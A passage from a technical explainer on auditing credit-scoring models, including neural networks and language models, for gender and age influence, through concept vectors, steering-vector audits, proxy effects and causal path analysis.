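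A more serious limitation is that a concept vector includes whatever distinguishes the two sets of people. Suppose a hidden layer has one unit for "woman" and another for "part-time", and the auditor uses a simple kind of concept vector, the average activations of women minus those of men. Women average (1, 0.5) and men (0, 0.1), so v is (1, 0.4). The score's gradient with respect to the two units is (−0.12, 0) for Model A and (0, −0.30) for Model B. Multiplying and adding gives

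- Model A: (1 × −0.12) + (0.4 × 0) = −0.12
- Model B: (1 × 0) + (0.4 × −0.30) = −0.12

Both equal the outcome gap, and both models have a TCAV score of 0. In a model this simple, the concept vector is no better than a comparison of average scores at distinguishing direct from indirect influence. A fitted classifier would put more weight on the "woman" unit, but if it kept even a small positive weight on "part-time", Model B's TCAV score would still be 0. The problem is probably worse for age, because a vector for "under 25" will usually also point towards short credit histories.

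### How much concept vectors vary

The vector varies from run to run because the random examples do. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that an analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples.

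For tabular data, they trained small networks on American census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, and built vectors for "female" and "male" from the sex field. According to their fitted curves for one hidden layer, the variance of the "female" vector fell from 0.76 with 10 random examples to 0.10 with 300, and that of the "male" vector fell from 1.07 to 0.26. These curves level off above zero, so the variance follows the 1/N rule only approximately.

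The TCAV score can remain unstable even after the vector has stabilised. If many people have an S(x) close to zero, tiny changes in the vector flip their signs, and each flip changes the score. With one common type of classifier, the variance of the score for "female" levelled off at about 0.07 in the layer nearest the input. That is a standard deviation of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score from a single run would be very unreliable.

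Averaging helps because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Averaging fifty runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.27 to about 0.04. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest N for a stable TCAV score. For a stable vector, they recommend a large N and using the difference between average activations as the vector, which is also much faster to compute.

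Averaging also makes the significance test easy to pass. With 500 runs, the standard error falls to 0.012, so an average TCAV score of 0.53 would count as significant although it shows almost no consistent direction. A stable score can also be wrong, and Wenkmann and Garreau did not test accuracy, which requires data where the influence is known.

### Language models as credit scorers

Inner-layer methods are more useful for large language models, which can score an application written as text. Text can suggest gender in many ways, so no single flip test covers them all. Du and colleagues list credit scoring from raw text as a case where the hidden layers encode the writer's demographic group.

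General-purpose language models have not been especially good at this task. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA families on loan data from Germany, Ghana and the United States. With the default text format and no worked examples, none beat a logistic regression. On the German data, none beat the better of two trivial rules, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

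The wording of the application also mattered. Azime and colleagues wrote the same data as a list of fields, as short phrases ("age is 32, sex is female") and as full sentences. The more natural formats tended to be more accurate but had larger gaps between women and men. An ordinary network has no equivalent of this problem, since it always receives the same numbers in the same order. (The German gaps rest on the unreliable gender codes in the original German Credit data.)

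A flip test on newer models found small effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan application from 0 to 100. The applicant's finances stayed the same, while gender (man or woman), age ("young" or "old"), race, citizenship and education varied. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

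Women scored 0.53 points higher than men on average (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.81), and old applicants scored 0.41 points lower than young ones (0.10 to 0.71). Sixteen of the 18 models scored women higher, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The direction of the age effect varied more between models. Half a point would rarely change a decision, but Chupilkin used only one financial profile, and the effect could be larger for applicants with weaker finances.

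### The steering-vector audit

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) argue in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that such tests can miss a model's dependence on gender. For their credit task, they turned each of the 1,000 borrower records in the South German Credit dataset into a text profile and asked the model whether the customer was a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. The outcome is the probability of "Bad" divided by the combined probability of "Good" and "Bad".

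The South German Credit dataset does not record which borrowers were women, but the audit did not require this information. For the input-based test, the researchers wrote "female" or "male" into every profile. For the inner-layer test, they wrote "unknown" and changed the activations instead.

To find the direction for gender, they ran the models on sentences written by ChatGPT that contain gender stereotypes and gendered words. They gave more weight to sentences that the model associated strongly with one gender, and subtracted the average activations for neutral sentences. The resulting steering vector is a kind of concept vector, but the auditor adds it to the activations instead of only measuring the slope along it. The formula is

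h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here h is the activations in the chosen layer, h₀ is their average for neutral sentences, and v̂ is the gender direction with length 1. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal already in the profile. Adding λv introduces a chosen amount of gender signal, from λ = −1 (masculine) to λ = 1 (feminine). The researchers scaled v so that this range matches the range of gender signals in their sentences.

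They repeated this for 11 values of λ and fitted a straight line to the results. The sensitivity score is the slope of the line, which is the change in the probability of "Bad" per unit of λ. The table compares it with the input-based tests, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated men as bad risks more often.

| Model | "Female" instead of "male" | Women's instead of men's names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
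|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 or −1.30 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(Two of the paper's tables swap a pair of figures for Qwen.)

All four models are small and open. Three are general-purpose models released in 2024, and the other is a version of Llama 3 adapted for finance. For Llama, steering produced a score seven times as large as changing the word did. For Ministral, whether steering gave the larger score depended on the vector, and for Qwen the two methods roughly agreed.

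The columns are also on different scales. Changing "male" to "female" covers the whole distance between the two words, while the steering score covers one unit of λ, which is half the distance from the masculine end to the feminine end. Steering over the full range would lower Llama's probability of "Bad" by about 10 points.

### Three checks on the audit

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether the steering results could also occur with real text. They removed the gender field and added first names from American birth records, ranging from names given almost only to boys to names given almost only to girls. In all four models, more feminine names led to fewer "Bad" ratings. When only the most strongly gendered names were used, the gaps for Llama and Ministral came close to the steering scores. For Fin-Llama3, the names shifted ratings in the same direction as the steering, while the word "female"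 shifted them in the opposite direction.

This is the best evidence that the steering found a real dependence, but Llama's gap fell from 4.26 points to 1.26 when names slightly less exclusive to one sex were included. Gender alone is unlikely to explain such a steep drop, because a name that belongs to a woman nine times out of ten is still plainly a woman's name. Names given to only one sex may also differ in how common they are or which ethnic group they suggest.

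A second vector, built from texts by writers of known gender, pointed in nearly the same direction as the first, with a cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.97 (1 means identical direction). The two vectors' scores always had the same sign, but for Ministral the second score was less than half the first.

Finally, they checked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other variables. For each variable, they calculated a Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that the variable accounts for on its own:

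Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Steering changed the largest indices by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for changing the gender field and 0.07 for adding names. In Llama, for example, the index for credit history went from 0.33 to 0.34. Steering therefore did not disrupt how the models used the rest of the application, but the vector may still not be specific to gender, because any vector that added the same amount to every applicant's output would leave every index unchanged.

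### Real dependence or an artificial push?

A steering vector can change a model's output by moving its activations to values they would never reach in normal operation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports two clear cases. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change that occurs when the model does the task naturally. At full size they produced 54% and 82% of a reference effect, but they produced less than 2% when the researchers shrank them to the natural size.

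That result does not transfer directly to the credit audit. Shih and colleagues studied one task per model, which they chose because steering worked well on it. Cyberey and colleagues scaled their vectors to the models' range on sentences full of gender stereotypes. A loan application listing a checking account and a credit history probably carries a much weaker gender signal. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences they used for scaling may not represent the inputs in a real audit.

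An auditor can check for this problem by comparing steered activations with ordinary ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for a Gemma model and found that steered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11.

Pushing the activations in many other directions might change the credit rating just as much, and Cyberey and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. Even that comparison can be too easy to pass. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop a model from flattering its user, and its average effect was larger than that of any of 320 random directions. They then built 320 more vectors from the same pairs of examples used for the real vector, randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as the desired behaviour. Four of these had a larger effect than the real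 vector, which narrowly failed the preset test.

The swapped vectors are a demanding control because a quarter of them still pointed in much the same direction as the original. The equivalent for gender would be to shuffle the "feminine" and "masculine" labels and rebuild the vector. Reporting how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one would show how well the comparison can distinguish between them.

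*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a sensible distinction between the claims that probing and steering support. A probe supports a claim about correlation. Steering supports the claim that a particular edit changes the output under the tested conditions, but not that the model produces its ordinary outputs in that way. On this view, the credit audit shows that these models would rate applicants differently if the gender signal were strong enough, but not how much gender affects a typical applicant's rating.

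The input-based test is closer to actual use for a lender whose applications include a gender field but no names. In that test, Fin-Llama3 rates women as bad risks slightly more often than men, and the steering result doesn't change that. If the applications include names or free text, the steering score is a good reason to run more input tests with those cues.

The auditor could also use the same data to estimate the gap between ordinary female and male applicants. They would measure ρ, the gender signal already present, in real applications from both groups, convert the average difference into units of λ, and multiply it by the slope. If women's and men's applications differed by an average of 0.1 units, Llama's slope of −5.11 would imply a gap of about half a percentage point.

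## Influence through other variables when age or gender is left out

A lender that leaves gender out of its network will always get a flip-test result of zero, because there is no recorded gender to change. Gaps can still remain, as in the network that failed statistical parity on German Credit without gender as an input. A permitted variable, such as part-time work in Model B, may predict repayment in its own right and also be more common in one group. The network may also give a variable extra weight because it indicates gender, which partly restores the information the lender removed.

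### How a network rebuilds a missing attribute

Suppose repayment follows the pattern of Model A, so that 80% of men and 68% of women repay, and part-time work makes no difference within either group. As before, 40% of applicants are women, and 50% of the women and 10% of the men work part-time.

A network without gender as an input receives only whether each applicant works part-time. Of every 26 part-time applicants, 20 are women, so the repayment rate for part-time applicants is 0.80 − (20/26 × 0.12) = 0.708. Of every 74 full-time applicants, 20 are women, so the rate is 0.80 − (20/74 × 0.12) = 0.768. Training adjusts the network to match these rates, so it learns a 6-point penalty for part-time work. The penalty also applies to part-time men, although they repay as often as other men.

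The gap between women's and men's average scores shrinks from 12 points to 2.4, or 20% of its original size. That share is no coincidence. If gender shifts repayment by the same amount for everyone, and the network learns the right rate for every combination of permitted variables, then

gap passed on through proxies = direct gap × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in gender that the permitted variables explain. If they identify gender perfectly, R² is 1 and removing gender changes nothing. A network can get closer to this limit than a scorecard can, because its hidden units can respond to combinations of variables that reveal more together than separately.

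Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this shift in weight "induced discrimination". In their example, loan officers set interest rates by salary and race. A model trained on those decisions without race as an input puts weight on the applicant's zip code instead, in proportion to the correlation between zip code and race. They also simulated data, raising the correlation between a protected attribute and one permitted variable from 0 to 1. In a logistic regression that left out the protected attribute, the permitted variable's influence grew with the correlation.

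Their remedy is to train the model with the attribute and then average its score over the attribute's values:

f(x) = Σ P(z) × f(x, z)

Here z is the attribute, x is everything else, and P(z) is the share of applicants with each value of z. The table applies this to the example.

| Training | Part-time woman | Full-time woman | Part-time man | Full-time man | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
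| With gender | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 12 points |
| Without gender | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 2.4 points |
| With gender, then averaged | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0 |

Averaging would not change Model B, whose 12-point gap comes from a variable that predicts repayment by itself.

Grabowicz and colleagues also tried the method on German Credit, using only its numeric variables. Age and number of dependents were the two most correlated with sex. Over 30 random splits of the data, the averaged model kept the influence that these two variables had in the full model. Most of the other fairness methods they tested either used sex directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two. All of their models were logistic regressions, and the dataset's codes for sex are unreliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how weight moves between correlated variables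 than about women and men.

### Predicting gender from the permitted variables

The simplest check for proxies is to train a second model to predict the missing attribute from the lender's inputs. Navya and colleagues did this with logistic regression and XGBoost to get their AUC of 0.65 for gender in the Taiwanese data. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status. Models given only financial variables did worse and relied mainly on the latest bill and the credit limit.

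An AUC of 0.65 is modest, although Navya and colleagues treat it as proof that removing gender does not work. If the predictions have similar bell-shaped distributions for women and men, this AUC corresponds to classifying about 64% of customers correctly, compared with 60% for guessing "woman" every time, because 60% of the customers are women. The corresponding R² is only about 0.07, so a 12-point direct gap would shrink to less than 1 point once the lender removed gender. A better predictor might infer gender more accurately, and the gender of a few customers may be much easier to predict than average.

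Being able to predict gender from the inputs does not show that the credit model uses that information, and the same is true of a probe on a hidden layer. In the Taiwanese models that used only financial data, the latest repayment status was generally the most important variable for predicting default. Navya and colleagues' table of financial signals for gender lists the credit limit and past bills, but not the latest repayment status. The credit limit and past bills also affected the default predictions, but usually less than the latest repayment status did.

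Navya and colleagues compared Shapley values between men and women to look for gender in the default models themselves. They report t-statistics of −6.98 for age, −2.09 for marital status and 2.40 for education. They interpret these as showing that age and marital status influence predictions more for women, and education more for men.

A t-statistic is a difference divided by its standard error. Like the chi-squared value, it grows with the sample even if the difference stays the same. To express the difference in standard deviations, an auditor can multiply by a factor that depends on the group sizes:

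d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The difference for age is small either way, at about 0.08 standard deviations if the comparison used all 18,112 women and 11,888 men, or about 0.18 if it used a random fifth of them. The differences for marital status and education would be about a third as large as that for age, and their t-statistics only just pass the usual 5% threshold of 1.96.

The differences also don't necessarily mean that the models treat age differently for women and men. Navya and colleagues say the differences appear even when gender is not an input. As under Model B, any difference between the group averages must then come from differences in the customers' data, such as women being younger on average.

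### Removing the traces of gender and scoring again

An auditor can apply the method of Adler and colleagues to find out whether a model uses proxies. The auditor removes the information about gender from the other variables, one variable at a time, and scores the applicants again.

For a numeric variable, the procedure matches people by their rank within their own group. Suppose a woman at the 30th percentile of women's incomes earns €1,800 a month, and a man at the 30th percentile of men's incomes earns €2,200. The procedure replaces both incomes with the midpoint, €2,000. After the auditor does this at every percentile, income has the same distribution for women and men but still separates high earners from low earners. To remove traces of age, the auditor first divides age into bands and treats each band as a group.

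For a yes-or-no variable, the procedure gives each group the same share of yes values. In the data for Model B, it sets part-time work at 30% for both sexes by switching 20 of every 100 women to full-time and 20 of every 100 men to part-time. Both sexes then average 0.71, and the 12-point gap disappears. At a threshold of 0.70, 20% of the decisions change.

Adler and colleagues measure a variable's indirect influence by how much accuracy a model loses when they remove the variable's traces from the data. They tested this on simulated data in which variable B was twice variable A, and C was the negative of A. A decision tree used only A, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 53% when they removed the traces of either B or C. An earlier method that shuffles inputs detected no influence from B or C.

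On German Credit, the accuracy measure ranked the variables almost arbitrarily. Adler and colleagues suspected that the models were poor and had memorised some of the training data, so that altering a variable could raise or lower accuracy by chance. They switched to *consistency*, the share of applicants whose decision stays the same after the alteration, regardless of the recorded outcome. The results were smoother, and the top three variables were credit amount, checking-account status and number of existing credits. Neither age nor sex was among them. One of the three models was a neural network, but it had no hidden layer, so it was much closer to logistic regression than to the networks lenders might use today.

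Accuracy and consistency don't show which group the proxies favour, so the auditor should also compare average scores before and after the change. The method can also miss proxies formed by combining variables. Suppose half of the women work part-time and have children, and the other half do neither, while half of the men work part-time but have no children, and the other half have children but don't work part-time. Each variable is then equally common among women and men, so the procedure changes nothing, even though a network could identify gender perfectly from the two variables together.

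*Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* instead removes the traces of gender from the other inputs before training. It predicts each input from gender and trains the scorecard on the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. The experiment's dataset, South German Credit, does not record gender, so the researchers assigned an artificial gender based on checking-account status, then weakened the link by switching the assigned gender of some people at random. The ordinary scorecard exceeded their limit for unfairness once the association between gender and account status reached about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted scorecard stayed below the limit and showed no loss of accuracy for associations up to 0.6. But the test set had only about 300 loans, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

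As a side effect, the adjustment makes the score depend directly on gender, which a flip test would detect. Under Model B, the residual for part-time work is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a part-time woman and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a part-time man. Multiplying by the 0.30 penalty takes 15 points from the woman and 27 from the man. The group averages are now equal, but recording an applicant as a woman instead of a man adds 12 points. Women and men with the same account status also received different numbers of points in the credit experiment.

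### Re-estimating the model with age controlled for

In the Federal Reserve's 2007 study, length of credit history was a stronger proxy for age than any variable was for gender. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) used the same records in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* to examine how far individual variables act as proxies for age, gender or race.

The analysis covered 232,467 people and 312 variables from the credit bureau TransUnion. A person counted as bad if they fell at least 90 days behind on an account during the 18 months from June 2003. Some variables had correlations of up to 0.4 with age, higher than any variable's correlation with repayment.

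The researchers first built an ordinary model with three scorecards: one for people with few accounts, one for people with serious payment problems and one for everyone else. They then re-estimated its weights in eight settings that removed differences in race, gender or age, and scored everyone as if they belonged to the same group. A change in a variable's weight is a sign that the variable had partly acted as a proxy for race, gender or age.

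Removing differences in race or gender changed average scores by less than 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In all three age-neutral settings, however, young people's scores fell and older people's rose, so the ordinary model had slightly favoured the young.

Avery and colleagues traced most of this to one variable, the average age of a person's accounts, on the scorecard for people with several accounts and no serious payment problems. They compared its weight for the account ages most typical of people aged 30 or under with its weight for those most typical of people aged 62 or over. The weight for the older accounts was 0.72 higher in the ordinary model, which leaves age out, and about 0.97 higher in the age-neutral models. Leaving age out therefore made the variable about a quarter weaker.

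Models without age penalise short credit histories less. This is surprising, because older people repay more reliably overall, so one might expect these models to reward long histories more. It probably happens because, among people with equally old accounts and otherwise similar records, the younger ones repaid better. A model that cannot use age gives some of this advantage to everyone with a short history. The mechanism is the same as in the part-time example, except that here it helps the group that the variable otherwise hurts. Recent immigrants, who often have short histories for their age, also scored lower in the age-neutral models.

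This is consistent with the earlier finding that removing the average age of accounts raised the scores of people under 30 by 5.4 points on one scorecard. Using the variable lowers young people's scores because they have newer accounts, but its weight would have been even larger, and their scores lower still, if the model had controlled for age. An auditor who measures how much account age contributes to the gap between young and old will therefore report a disadvantage for the young, while one who measures how the variable's role as a proxy changes that gap will report a small advantage.

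The second question was fairly easy to answer for the scorecards because each variable has weights that a person can compare. For a neural network, the auditor would have to train one version with age and one without, then compare how their scores change with account age. A network could also combine many variables to estimate age more precisely, which could make its proxy effect larger than the one in the scorecards, and the effect could have the opposite sign.

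### When leaving gender out can hurt women

The direction of a proxy effect depends on which group repays more often when the other variables are equal. Suppose that among applicants with the same finances, 85% of women and 75% of men repay, and that 40% of these applicants are women. A network without gender as an input gives all of them a score of 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.79. At a threshold of 0.80, it rejects the women along with the men, although the women's repayment rate is above the threshold. If the lender instead sets interest rates by score, it charges the women more than their repayment rate warrants.

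Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues studied this problem in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, using a large public dataset from a global online lender. They simulated three legal regimes: lenders could collect gender and use it in their models, collect it but not use it as an input, or not collect it at all.

A summary of their results by Ovchinnikov (2022), *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, concludes that collecting data on gender may reduce discrimination and make lending more profitable. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* adds that removing gender may harm women. This is consistent with Coots and colleagues' study of an American online lender, where a model without gender overestimated the risk of lending to women.

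The result does not necessarily hold for every lender. If women repaid *less* often than men with the same finances, leaving gender out would raise women's scores. An auditor can find out which case applies by comparing repayment between women and men with the same score, but only if someone has recorded or estimated the borrowers' gender. For this reason, Kelley and colleagues argue in *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* (Smith School of Business) that lenders should at least be able to collect gender data to check their models, and should be accountable for how they use it.

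### Tracing the paths from gender to the score

A gap that comes entirely from other variables can still have several sources, and an auditor may object to some and accept others. Causal path analysis tries to separate them. It starts with a graph in which each arrow means that one variable affects another. Suppose a lender's score depends on gender, monthly income and the length of the loan, and the graph has four paths:

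- gender → score
- gender → income → score
- gender → loan length → score
- gender → income → loan length → score

In this made-up example, men earn €3,000 a month and borrow for 24 months on average, while women earn €2,500 and borrow for 20. Each additional €1,000 of income lengthens the loan by 4 months. Women also get loans 2 months shorter than men with the same income. The model is

score = 0.70 + 0.06 × income in thousands − 0.005 × months − 0.02 if a woman

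Men average 0.76 and women 0.73. When all the relationships are linear, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows.

| Path from gender to score | Calculation | Effect for women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.02 | −2 points |
| Through income only | −0.5 × 0.06 | −3 points |
| Through loan length only | −2 × −0.005 | +1 point |
| Through income, then loan length | −0.5 × 4 × −0.005 | +1 point |
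| Total | | −3 points |

The outcome gap equals the effect through income alone, but only because the effects through the other three paths cancel out. If the lender removed the direct penalty and changed nothing else in the model, the flip test would give zero, but a 1-point gap would remain.

A neural network has no single effect per arrow, so the auditor compares average scores under hypothetical inputs. Following the definitions in Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, with men as the baseline:

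direct effect = average f(woman, men's other data) − average f(man, men's other data)

indirect effect = average f(woman, women's other data) − average f(woman, men's other data)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the gap if nothing else affects both gender and the other data. The direct effect is the result of a flip test on the men. If the network doesn't take gender as an input, the direct effect is zero and the whole gap is indirect.

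The choice of baseline can change the result a lot when inputs interact. Suppose a model subtracts 0.20 (20 points) from the scores of part-time women and nothing from anyone else's. If half the women and 10% of the men work part-time, the gap between men's and women's average scores is 10 points. A flip test run on the men gives a direct effect of 2 points, and one run on the women gives 10. Grabowicz and colleagues consider the choice between these baselines arbitrary and average over all applicants instead, which gives 5.2 points if 60% of applicants are men. Their measure also doesn't depend on the direction of the causal arrows between gender and the other variables, which helps when that direction is unknown.

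*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) measures causal influence as the probability that a decision would change. The *sufficiency* score for being a man is the share of rejected women whom the model would have accepted if they had been men, including the effects of any resulting differences, such as different work. The *necessity* score is the share of accepted men whom the model would have rejected if they had been women.

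With a threshold of 0.70, Model B accepts 50% of women and 90% of men. If gender affects who works part-time, and being a man never turns an acceptance into a rejection, sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.80 and necessity is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.9 = 0.44. Without the second assumption, sufficiency could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00. More data on acceptance rates would not narrow this range, because the rates are the same for every value in it.

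Galhotra and colleagues' scores include influence through proxies, which a flip test misses. In simulated credit data where age and sex acted only through account status and savings, they found that their scores detected the influence of both attributes, whereas Shapley values and permutation importance put it close to zero. Judging by their scores on the real German Credit data, a better checking-account balance was more likely to reverse a rejection for older applicants than for younger ones. They attribute this to younger applicants' weaker credit histories. Both results depend on a causal graph they assumed.

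### Two path analyses of German Credit

Chiappa and Gillam drew a graph for German Credit in which sex affects the outcome along three paths. One is direct, one runs through the applicant's checking account, savings and housing, and one runs through the amount and duration of the loan. Age is a separate cause. They chose to remove the direct path and the one through accounts, savings and housing, but to leave the loan terms as recorded.

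One method first estimates the part of each applicant's data, such as their savings, that sex and age do not explain. It keeps this part, recalculates the savings as if the applicant had the baseline sex, and predicts the outcome from the corrected data. If the assumed formula is too simple, the unexplained part will still contain traces of sex. To prevent this, training penalises the model when the distribution of that part differs between women and men.

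The training set had 700 loans and the test set had 300. Early in training, the correction lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 73.67%, a difference of three loans. By the end, accuracy was 76.00% with or without it. Removing the unwanted paths therefore barely changed accuracy, perhaps because sex had little effect along them. The accuracy figures do not measure that effect.

Kanubala and colleagues made the opposite choice about loan terms and treated them as a place where the bank could discriminate. In their graph, sex affects the terms directly and through the applicant's other characteristics, and the terms then affect repayment. Their results are averages from a model that assumes straight-line relationships:

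| Hypothetical change | Loan duration | Loan amount | Odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give women the terms they would get as men | +10% | +20% | −9% |
| Give men the terms they would get as women | −9% | −16% | +10% |

A 9% drop in the odds would lower a 70% chance of repayment to about 68%. A little less than half of the effect on repayment came from the direct path between sex and loan terms, and the rest came through other characteristics.

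If these estimates are right, women's smaller and shorter loans made them more likely to repay, which narrowed the 7.5-point gap in bad rates between the people coded as women and those coded as men. But the estimates would be the same if women had asked for smaller loans, which would not be discrimination by the bank. Both analyses also depend on codes that mix single men with women. Neither measured the paths to a lender's score; Kanubala and colleagues' paths end in actual repayment.

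### What the data cannot check

An auditor has to assume more to estimate effects on repayment than to estimate effects on the network's score. Many things that affect repayment, such as illness or help from relatives, are missing from the records. If one of them also affects loan terms, the estimated effect of the terms on repayment will be wrong. Chiappa and Gillam call an effect *non-identifiable* when a hidden common cause prevents anyone from calculating it from the recorded variables by ordinary methods. A network's score has no hidden causes because it depends only on its inputs, and the auditor can query the network with any combination of them.

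Hidden causes can still distort how influence on a score is divided between paths. In the four-path example, suppose family wealth raises both income and loan length. In the records, loans are 4 months longer for each additional €1,000 of income, but income itself might account for only 1 of those months. The path through income and then loan length would then contribute 0.25 points instead of 1, and the path through loan length alone would contribute 1.75. The total would still be 2 points, and the lender's records would be the same. An auditor who objects only to the lender's direct influence on loan length would reach quite different conclusions from these two divisions.

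The arrows in the graph must also point in the right direction. Le Quy and colleagues' diagram of German Credit shows which variables depend on each other, but not which one affects the other. Savings could affect how much someone borrows, or plans to borrow could affect how much the person saves first. A removal audit such as Adler and colleagues' doesn't require choosing a direction, but it counts any correlation with gender as influence, whatever caused it.

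Finally, the people in a lender's records are not a random sample of women and men. The same diagram links sex directly to age, although a person's sex does not affect their age. The link probably reflects who applied for loans and whom the bank accepted. Differences in income or savings between the women and men in the records could also come from this selection, but a graph with an arrow from gender to income would represent them as effects of gender.

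## Testing the measures where the true influence is known

A lender's records cannot confirm that an auditor has drawn the right causal graph, and they cannot confirm a Shapley value or a concept score either. Researchers therefore try these methods on cases where they already know the answer. They use three kinds of test:

- With simulated data, the researchers write the rule that decides who repays, so they know how age or gender affects the outcomes.
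- With a known model, they build the scoring formula by hand or control which inputs it receives, so they know what can affect the scores.
- With real data, they check whether the measured influence follows the ground-truth pattern, for example whether it is most negative for the groups that repaid least often.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the earlier example, women repay 12 points less often than men, and part-time work has no effect on repayment. A network without gender as an input still learns a 6-point penalty for part-time work. A method that reports this penalty describes the network correctly but would fail a test based on the simulated outcomes.

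In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) give the same warning about earlier benchmarks. To solve the problem, they simulate inputs that are independent of each other. They prove that the most accurate possible model must then use the inputs that determine the outcome, so the two kinds of truth coincide. But independent inputs cannot be proxies for each other, so such data cannot be used to test how well a method handles proxies.

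Which method performs better can also depend on whether the test uses the truth about the data or the truth about the model. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Shapley values with conditional draws found more of the 40 genes than those with independent draws. On the loan model described earlier, the independent version better predicted what would happen if an applicant's data changed. An auditor usually needs the truth about the model, so a method's success at finding causes in data is a weak reason to choose it.

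### Concept vectors on a rule with two relevant features

*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) reports the most direct test of concept vectors on tables. It uses TabNet, a neural network that selects which columns to use in a series of steps. A concept is a condition on the columns, such as "age < 25". The score is the average slope along the concept vector rather than the share of positive slopes, so it can be negative and reflects the size of the effect.

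They first trained TabNet on a million simulated rows in which only two features, X1 and X2, matter. A row belongs to class 1 if X1 and X2 have opposite signs and to class 0 if they have the same sign (an exclusive-or rule). Neither feature is informative alone, so comparing rows with positive and negative X1 would show no difference in outcomes, even though switching the sign of X1 always changes the correct class.

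The scores had the signs the rule requires. "X1 positive and X2 negative" pushed predictions towards class 1, as did the reverse combination, while "both positive" and "both negative" pushed them towards class 0. Two other concepts, "X5 positive" and "X10 negative", were irrelevant. The linear classifiers detected them in the network's activations no better than chance, and Pendyala and Choi discarded the corresponding vectors after a statistical test.

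This was a fairly easy test. Every row in class 1 satisfies one of the first two concepts, so a vector for either concept points towards examples of class 1 almost by definition. The irrelevant concepts were also easy to reject because the network had not kept them in a readable form. It would be harder to reject a property that the network encodes but does not use, such as gender in a hidden unit that does not affect later layers.

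### Concept vectors on the Adult income data

Pendyala and Choi then used the Adult dataset, a set of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Because the data cover income rather than credit, the results are evidence about the method but don't show how lenders' networks treat people.

The test used vectors for five concepts. In the training data, people under 25 were the most likely to have low incomes, followed by people from Mexico, women, people from India and people with doctorates. The concept scores followed the same order.

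Five groups can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be due to chance. But the match does not show that the network used age or gender directly, because a concept vector also captures proxies, such as shorter working hours among people under 25. If the network predicts income well, a vector that captures everything typical of a group will tend to follow that group's income, whichever columns the network uses.

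Example rows from the training data, the test data and CTGAN, a network that generates realistic artificial rows, all gave the same order. The researchers also tried drawing each column at random from its full range, which could produce rows such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. With these rows, the accuracy of the linear classifiers varied so much that the vectors were unreliable.

To check this explanation, they used randomly drawn values in the exclusive-or simulation, where the features are independent. The results were almost identical to the original ones. The broken relationships between columns therefore probably caused the problem in the census data.

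In the last experiment, Pendyala and Choi altered the training data to produce networks with different gender gaps. When a network predicted high incomes for women much less often than for men, the score for "female" was strongly negative and the score for "male" strongly positive. As the gap approached zero, so did the difference between the scores. They propose this difference as a measure of fairness that an auditor can calculate for each layer.

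The outcome gaps in these networks were known, but not how gender influenced the predictions. The experiment therefore supports using concept scores to track a gap, but it doesn't show whether they can separate gender's direct influence from its influence through proxies. The "female" and "male" results are also effectively one finding, because the concepts are opposites and their vectors should point in nearly opposite directions.

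### A simulated lender with distorted records

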